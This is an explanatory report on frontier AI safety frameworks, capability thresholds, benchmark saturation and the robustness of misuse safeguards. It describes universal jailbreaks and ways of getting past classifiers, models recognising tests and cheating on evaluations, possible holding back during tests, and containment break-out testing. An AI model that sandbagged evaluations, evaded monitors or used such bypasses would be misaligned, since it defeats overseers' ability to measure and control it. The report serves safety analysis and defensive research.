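The margin protects only against uncertainty that the testers know about. If weak elicitation hides 20 points, a model whose true score is 100 scores 80 on average, and the developer catches it about 36 per cent of the time. The testers would be no less confident in their result. TEPCO's 145 tsunami simulations had the same flaw. Their results varied, but none of them included the earthquake fault that mattered.

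The rule also becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model does well on every available test, "cannot rule out" applies to it and all its successors, so the developer can no longer use the rule to tell whether a model is slightly or far above the threshold. Anthropic reached a similar point with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. That is a sensible replacement, because it requires Anthropic to consider what would happen if the model were dangerous.

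Even when the rule works, safety after a precautionary decision depends on the safeguards the developer activates. These must already exist and be strong enough for a model whose true ability nobody has established.

### OpenAI's Critical decision on Astra

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and not only as a precaution. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it was. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, about seven months after the first at High.

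Under the framework, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, so a developer can withhold the model while it finishes them. A Critical model also needs them during development. But a company can confirm that a model is Critical only by testing it, when the model or an unfinished version of it already exists. The company must therefore rely on a forecast to have the safeguards ready before the training run that might produce such a model.

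OpenAI's own account suggests that its preparation was incomplete. OpenAI said the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving another of its models had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring and containing models during training. It did have a warning in February, when it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level before Critical. But OpenAI had not designed High as an alert level set at a stated distance from Critical. The coping time turned out to be seven months, which OpenAI could not have known in February.

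OpenAI had changed its procedures by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before release to customers. During training, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it isolates the model from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Testing the containment against the strongest available attacker is closer to a stress test than anything in the 2025 framework. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

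### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is different because the company can reach it based on an expectation alone. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress in AI abilities at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

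*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both judgments can be true, and declaring early gives the company time to prepare, which is the purpose of an alert level.

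The declaration may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August report, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's separate study of Anthropic's research that the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had warned investors that it had not always noticed accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, and it was considering revising the policy again to keep humans in control of model development.

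### Nuclear practice and risk thresholds

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argue that AI developers' frameworks fall well short of nuclear practice. The texts support them on several points. European regulators expect nuclear plants to be designed for natural hazards as rare as once in 10,000 years, and the IAEA gives a rough failure rate for safety systems. Anthropic's policy has no comparable figure for acceptable risk or for how often its safeguards may fail, and OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

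AI developers have a good reason not to give numerical failure rates. Reactor engineers have decades of records on pumps and floods, whereas nobody knows how many people will try to build a biological weapon with an AI model. An invented rate could mislead, as TEPCO's estimate for large tsunamis did. The nuclear stress tests, however, needed no probabilities. Operators assumed that each protection failed and worked out how long they would have to respond. An AI developer could do the same for its filters or the secrecy of its weights, but none of the three frameworks requires this before release.

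*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, for example a maximum increase in the chance of a large cyberattack. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

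If people make ten serious attempts a year to misuse a model, safeguards stop 99 in 100, and the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the expected number of additional successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 a year, or one in a thousand years. If a universal jailbreak lets every attempt through, the expected number rises to one in ten years. The jailbreak doesn't change the model's capability, so it would not trigger a capability threshold, but it would push the risk past a threshold of one additional successful attack in 500 years.

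The inputs are guesses, so the three authors would not yet let such an estimate decide a release. A developer might also object that the jump is less sudden than the arithmetic implies. The critique of OpenAI's framework faults its details but predicts that small-scale misuse will come first and be noticed, after which the company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines. The harm would then grow gradually, provided that the first attackers are clumsy enough to be caught and nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights.

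## Capability measurements: gradual trends and sudden jumps

Whether harm grows gradually depends partly on whether ability does. If ability rises evenly, the successor to a model that tested well below a capability threshold will still be below it, or only slightly above, at the next round of tests, but if ability can jump, the successor may be far past the threshold by then. Under Anthropic's policy, up to six months can pass between scheduled risk reports. Averaged over many tests, AI progress since 2024 looks even enough for that schedule, but on some individual tests, models went from almost no success to mostly succeeding in less than six months.

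### A steady index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

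Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each new leading model beat the previous one by at most about 3 points, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate.

The index is too imprecise to show whether a model has just crossed a threshold. Epoch puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the best models take more than five months to improve by the width of that interval. A steady trend can also change slope. A forecaster who extended the older trend from September 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 144 in June 2026, which is more than 18 points too low, or about 16 months of progress at the newer rate.

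Averaging hides jumps as well. If one test in a simple average of 40 goes from 0 to 60 per cent, the average rises by only 1.5 points. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but it also dilutes a change in any single ability. Capability thresholds are about single abilities, such as breaking into networks.

### Large moves on single tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical in cybersecurity, scored 62.7 per cent in the same standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change".

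Two earlier OpenAI models make the rise look less sudden. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, released in April, and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Converted to odds (7.8 per cent is 7.8 to 92.2), the scores grew about 21-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about 20-fold from Sol to Astra. Measured by these multiples, about half of the rise happened while the score was still below 8 per cent, so anyone waiting for a high score would have missed it. The score is not a probability, however, so odds are only one possible scale, and three models cannot establish a trend.

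Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, show a similar change over a longer period. The best score was about 5 per cent when the benchmark launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and OpenAI later reported 98 per cent for Astra. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

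The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the measurement closest to a dangerous ability. Its simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that the model could take over a well-protected company. Even so, the average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while the number of complete attacks went from none to three.

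### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether jumps of this kind are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (weights) could hardly add three-digit numbers, while larger versions did much better than chance.

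Another example is a test of word meaning called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar design, later did better than guessing. So a plausible explanation for a model's failure is weak evidence that a larger model will fail too.

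Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the scoring. Testers usually mark an addition as correct only if every digit is right. If a model slowly gets better at each digit, the chance that all of them are right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When the researchers gave the same models credit for partly correct answers, measured progress was gradual, as Quanta Magazine describes. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

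Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make small improvements look like a jump, and they found six tasks on which a finer measure improved in small models whose ordinary scores had not changed. But they pointed out that some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to get every digit of a long answer right.

Later work suggests that coarse scoring does not explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions at successive stages of training and scored them in three ways, two of which measured the probability that the model gave to each answer. All three scores began to improve at the same point, once the model's error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. A 2025 survey, *Emergent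 Abilities in Large Language Models*, concluded that finer measures smooth away some jumps but not all. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point sometimes split into two distinct groups.

Particular abilities are hard to predict even where progress is smooth. The average error in predicting text falls with scale along well-established curves, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found the literature much less conclusive about how particular abilities change with scale. Anthropic's old compute buffer depended on predicting such abilities.

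Whether sudden jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored matters less for capability thresholds than the dispute suggests. An all-or-nothing score may be a poor measure of what a model has learned, but it can be a good measure of harm, because some harms occur only if every step succeeds. If a smoother quantity underlies that score, testers can use it as a warning. The work of Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore offers some reassurance, as long as testers know which quantity to track and do so before the final score moves.

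### A 32-step attack as arithmetic

AISI's simulated attack shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row, and each step independently has the same chance p of success, its chance of completing the whole attack is p³².

| Success per step | Whole attack succeeds | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of no complete attack in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
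| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 98% | 52.4% | 23.3 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 | Practically zero |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% takes the whole attack from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. The model has become ten times less likely to fail at any given step, but a tester who measured single steps would have seen only a modest improvement in the scores.

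Ten runs without a complete attack are also weak evidence of safety. With a 90 per cent success rate at each step, all ten runs would fail about seven times in ten, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would expect three or four successes. Even a true success rate of 26 per cent for the complete attack would produce ten failures in a row one time in 20.

Real attacks violate the independence assumption in both directions. A model that misunderstands the network early may fail at many later steps, so its runs tend to go well or badly as a whole. If half of the runs had 99 per cent success per step and the other half 91 per cent, the average would be 95 per cent, but 39 per cent of attacks would succeed instead of 19. A single hard step has the opposite effect. With 31 steps at 99 per cent and one at 10 per cent, the average is about 96 per cent, but only 7 per cent of attacks succeed. A new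 technique that made the hard step as reliable as the others would raise the overall success rate about tenfold.

Under the simple model, if a run ends at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps in AISI's tests corresponds to about 95.3 per cent success per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to about 97.6 per cent. At those rates, the simple model predicts roughly two complete attacks in ten runs for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview. AISI saw none and three complete attacks, respectively. Ten runs are too few to reject the simple model, but one would expect fewer complete attacks than it predicts if some of the late steps are harder than the rest.

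The number of complete attacks also changed between versions of a model with the same product name. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in its training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could account for much of the difference between three and six. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A company that tests only when it launches a new model could miss a change like this.

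### Gains without new training

The same arithmetic applies to changes in the software around the model, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a program checks each step and lets the model retry a failed step once. If the program catches every failure and the second try is independent of the first, the success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4 to 72.5 per cent.

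In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three sources. A user can let the model work longer on a problem, build better tools and software around it, or give it restricted assets such as classified data. Their example of better software is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first AI agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

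Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of this kind in 2023. Goemans and colleagues cite that review for the finding that specialised data sets can bring gains equivalent to training with 1,000 times as much computing power. This is a high-end example for favourable tasks, so gains this large should not be expected everywhere.

Measurements from 2026 show how large the effect can be when the model stays the same.

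| Model and test | What changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's memory features instead of the standard set-up | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | Two memory settings | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Best models, AISI's shorter cyber tasks | 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The hours in the last row are the length of task, in human working time, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.)

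ARC Prize published both Astra scores together. In its standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

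OpenAI had explained the difference in July, when it investigated Sol's low score. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play when the record grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize itself ran the comparison for Astra.

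ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can test every company's models the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. For a capability threshold, however, the higher score is the relevant one, because people who misuse a model can use the same memory features as any other customer. Whether a model crossed a threshold of 80 per cent on such a test would have depended on two settings.

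The token budget matters at least as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8 per cent of its shorter cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models need more tokens for tasks that take a person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In the table, the task length is seven times as long with the larger budget. AISI estimated in February that this length doubles every 4.7 months, which means the smaller budget hid about 13 months of progress.

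Giving a model more tokens does not improve its results on every task. AISI saw large gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, but none beyond the usual budget on a medical test. More tokens may also help little with biological questions that only a laboratory experiment could answer.

A harness can also do better simply because it is faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared OpenAI's own coding harness with a generic one on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. OpenAI's harness did much better within the normal time limit, but most of the difference disappeared when models in the generic harness had longer. Testers could therefore approximate some of the benefit of an attacker's better software by allowing more time. An attacker who needs 32 times as long may still succeed, so failure under a short time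 limit is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked 61 published results and found no stated token limit for 42 of them. Without that limit, a reader cannot tell whether a model was unable to do a task or ran out of tokens.

Goemans and his co-authors consider the absolute ceiling of a model's capabilities increasingly elusive. They conclude that developers should stop looking for it and instead ask what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This resembles choosing a design flood and has the same weakness, because someone may have more resources or a better idea than the developers assumed.

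### Tests that reach their ceiling

Testers can also miss a jump simply because their tasks aren't difficult enough to measure it, just as a river gauge with a 6-metre scale gives the same reading whether the water is at 6 metres or 9.

METR's time horizons are the clearest case. METR gives models software tasks labeled with the time skilled people need to complete them, then fits a curve to the success rates to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) released a new task set, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even this set "nearly saturated".

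METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the period and the method. METR originally estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though METR cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent in March after finding a modelling error. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Over six months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 at the slowest of these rates and 4.1 at the fastest. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing power on the newer training methods.

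The measurements may not be able to show whether a sudden jump occurred. In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that higher values were unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so testers need tasks on which the model often fails. If the model passes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

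AISI had the same trouble with its cyber tasks. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A model with a true success rate of 61 per cent on tasks of that length would solve six different ones in a row about one time in 20. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Its published trend is therefore comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

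*Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It gives GPT-5.5 a time horizon of about 3 minutes, but the uncertainty is wide. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes, so the top is nearly 80 times the bottom, or more than six doublings.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Because these scores are at or near the maximum, the tests could not distinguish a slightly more capable successor from a vastly more capable one. Testers then have to build harder tests while models are improving. AISI is developing simulated networks with active defenders for this reason, but scores from different tests do not form a trend. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may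 delay its results for some time after a model's release or lead it to skip the model.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it would in use, which has become harder to defend. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred the identity of one of the people running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

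Cheating and recognising a test can distort scores in opposite directions. A model that finds the answer key looks more able than it is, so its developer may add safeguards too early, which costs money but does no great harm. A model that recognises a test and holds back looks less able than it is, so its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Neither AISI report shows a model deliberately failing in order to stay below a threshold, but they do show that a model can notice where it is, which it would need to do to hold back only during tests.

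Repeating a test does not remove this error. If a model holds back in every run, neither more runs nor a larger token budget will raise its low score. Additional runs will narrow the statistical interval around the score, making testers more confident in a wrong figure.

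## Experiments on misuse safeguards under persistent attack

If testers underrate a model, because their tests were too easy or because the model held back, its safeguards have to prevent harm that the developer did not expect. Safeguards that weaken slowly under attack give the developer time to notice, but safeguards that a single discovery can defeat have a cliff edge. Most of the evidence on whether safeguards fail slowly or suddenly comes from experiments in which companies and governments ask people to break them.

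### The layers around a hosted model

These experiments mostly concern models that developers run on their own computers, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. The model's trained refusals are backed up by filters, also called classifiers, which score text for harmfulness and block anything above a chosen score. An input filter reads the question, and an output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

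Account monitoring is slower, because staff and software review past exchanges. Developers can also use access limits to loosen the other layers for people they trust. Anthropic manually checks the legitimacy and security practices of some customers' organisations, and lets those it approves use models without its weapons filters. It also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new ones.

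Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway, and says it made this band wider than on earlier models. The wider band also means more refusals of legitimate work. This is a narrower sense of margin than the distance to failure, because a wider band catches more requests that look slightly suspicious but does much less against an attack that makes a dangerous request look ordinary.

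Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, measured what each layer adds. They took a random tenth of the prompts that attackers had written for one of their experiments and ran them against different set-ups:

| Set-up | Prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
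| The same, with an input filter | 2% |
| The same, with input and output filters | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions until they hardly asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, which included many of the most effective known attacks. Without filters, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the trained model, and with filters 4.4 per cent did. In both tests the filters provided nearly all the protection, and trained refusals hardly slowed determined attackers.

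### Thousands of hours against one design

Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it to train these filters. The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of getting past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a beginner trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many different questions and cannot check those answers.

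The researchers ran a paid attack programme through HackerOne, a company that organises them. Of 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each could earn up to $15,000 by getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The organisers explained how the system was built and told participants which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

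None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine of them answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

This prototype was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. But the half-detail standard probably made the attackers look more successful than they were. The best reports mostly came from exploiting the grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by producing very long answers that scored points for their length.

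One report did at first look like a universal jailbreak. The output filter had flagged the answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much longer failure, in which the filters did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Attack experiments do not catch a gap like this because the people running them switch the filters on first.

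In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

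A graph of how many people had beaten the challenge by each day would look like a cliff edge. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, but by the sixth day the attackers had learned more about them.

The public result also limits what the first experiment shows. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28 per cent of the time. The two set-ups differed, so this is only a rough check, but finding nothing in thousands of hours doesn't rule out a weakness that another group could find in a week.

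### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that later testing of the first design found 13 more high-risk attacks, on a version that refused far less ordinary traffic than the prototype. An attack is high-risk if it gets adequate answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Four of the 13 got adequate answers to all eight, and the attackers estimated that finding them had taken 27 hours on average.

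The researchers found that the two filters shared a weakness, much as the generators at Fukushima Daiichi had depended on switchgear in the same flooded basement. One filter read only the question and the other only the answer, so an attack got past both if neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone. The researchers replaced the pair with a filter that reads the answer together with the question. This filter detected many of these attacks.

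They then added a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a filter that needs more computation. It also makes different mistakes from the filters. Its scores agreed less with an external filter's than two external filters' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. This is some evidence that the layers can be made more independent, though the researchers trained the probe and the filters on largely the same data.

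| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the programme; outside experts found some |
| Probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

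The last row represents an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and its one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. The rate is nearly four times lower than in the first row, but one event is weak evidence for a rate. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer designs together give firmer evidence. Attackers found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries to these designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the first. If all the designs were equally strong, a split that favourable to the newer ones would occur only about one time in 20. This comparison is still approximate, because queries by the same person are not independent and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

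The reduction in computing is better established. Anthropic reports that the new system needs about 1 per cent extra computing, down from 23.7 per cent. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. A company is more likely to keep a filter running on every conversation if it needs little computing, and is better able to use a stricter setting when a model becomes more dangerous.

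Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science under two kinds of attack. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32 per cent under the other. They did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability even less.

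### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several companies' safeguards by attacking them. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards, so attackers can avoid the loss of ability that Anthropic measured.

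The time needed to break safeguards has grown. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, attacking both with questions about biological misuse. Breaking the earlier system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, using a vulnerability that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, which AISI rounds to 40 times the effort. AISI does not present this comparison as a trend.

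Most of the variation in how long safeguards hold is between types of request and between companies, rather than over time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of request. Across companies, the latest models took from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer can therefore have strong safeguards on the questions it has worked on and almost none on neighboring ones.

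The most recent figure comes from May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but the two figures concern different kinds of misuse, so they do not show that progress has stalled. Six hours looks like an improvement on the 10 minutes reported in the talk for non-biological requests, although the models may come from different companies.

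Anthropic's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak for 3,700 hours of work, including the time of participants who found none. AISI's figure of seven hours is the time one skilled team needed. Anthropic's average gives some idea of how quickly amateurs would find a jailbreak, but AISI's figure is the better guide for a well-funded group that can hire experts.

A large public competition on the security of AI agents, which AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, found that more capable models were hardly better at resisting attack. Scores on a test of general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to the effort that companies put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to misuse if it can follow a disguised exchange that a weaker filter cannot. Developers therefore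 cannot count on safeguards improving as models become more capable, and a model that jumps past a capability threshold may have only the same protection as its predecessor.

### Why a low measured failure rate is not enough

A filter that stops more than 95 per cent of a fixed set of attacks has been tested only against methods that existed when the set was assembled. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the particular defence, are a harder test. Many published defences had reported failure rates near zero but failed when researchers attacked them in this way. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work.

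Anthropic's record shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first paid programme found no universal jailbreak, the public challenge found one, and further paid testing of the first design found four. The two-stage filter withstood its programme, but experts working outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. No one has reported a universal jailbreak of the newest design after 1,736 hours of work, which is encouraging but weaker evidence of how it would perform over the next 10,000 hours.

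### Many independent attempts

The gradual case is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate of the safeguard per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Practically certain | Practically certain |
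| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

An attacker willing to try 5,000 times will almost certainly get past a safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time. But a small drop in the safeguard's reliability does not create a cliff edge. If the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, an attacker needs about a tenth fewer attempts, and the harm grows in proportion.

Account monitoring makes repeated attempts harder. If each failed attempt carries a 5 per cent chance that the developer closes the account, an attacker gets about 20 attempts per account and succeeds with only about 2 per cent of accounts before they close. The attacker therefore needs about 35 accounts for an even chance of getting an answer. Monitoring hardly changes the number of attempts needed, but each new account may require a new identity and means of payment, and the developer can look for attackers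 opening dozens of accounts.

Building a weapon also requires more than one answer. If a project depends on 20 questions and each takes 1,000 attempts on average, the attacker needs about 20,000 attempts and has to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

### One reusable bypass

All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that each successful attempt yields only one answer. A universal jailbreak breaks both assumptions, because the attacker learns from each failure while searching for it and, once they find it, can use it for every later question.

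The time needed per user then falls sharply. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, and using it takes five minutes. If 100 people each had to find their own, they would spend 700 hours. If one of them publishes it, the total is about 15 hours, or nine minutes each. AISI needed a similar 10 minutes for the earlier system because the vulnerability was already public. If several companies' models share the weakness, the same seven hours of work may be enough to jailbreak all of them.

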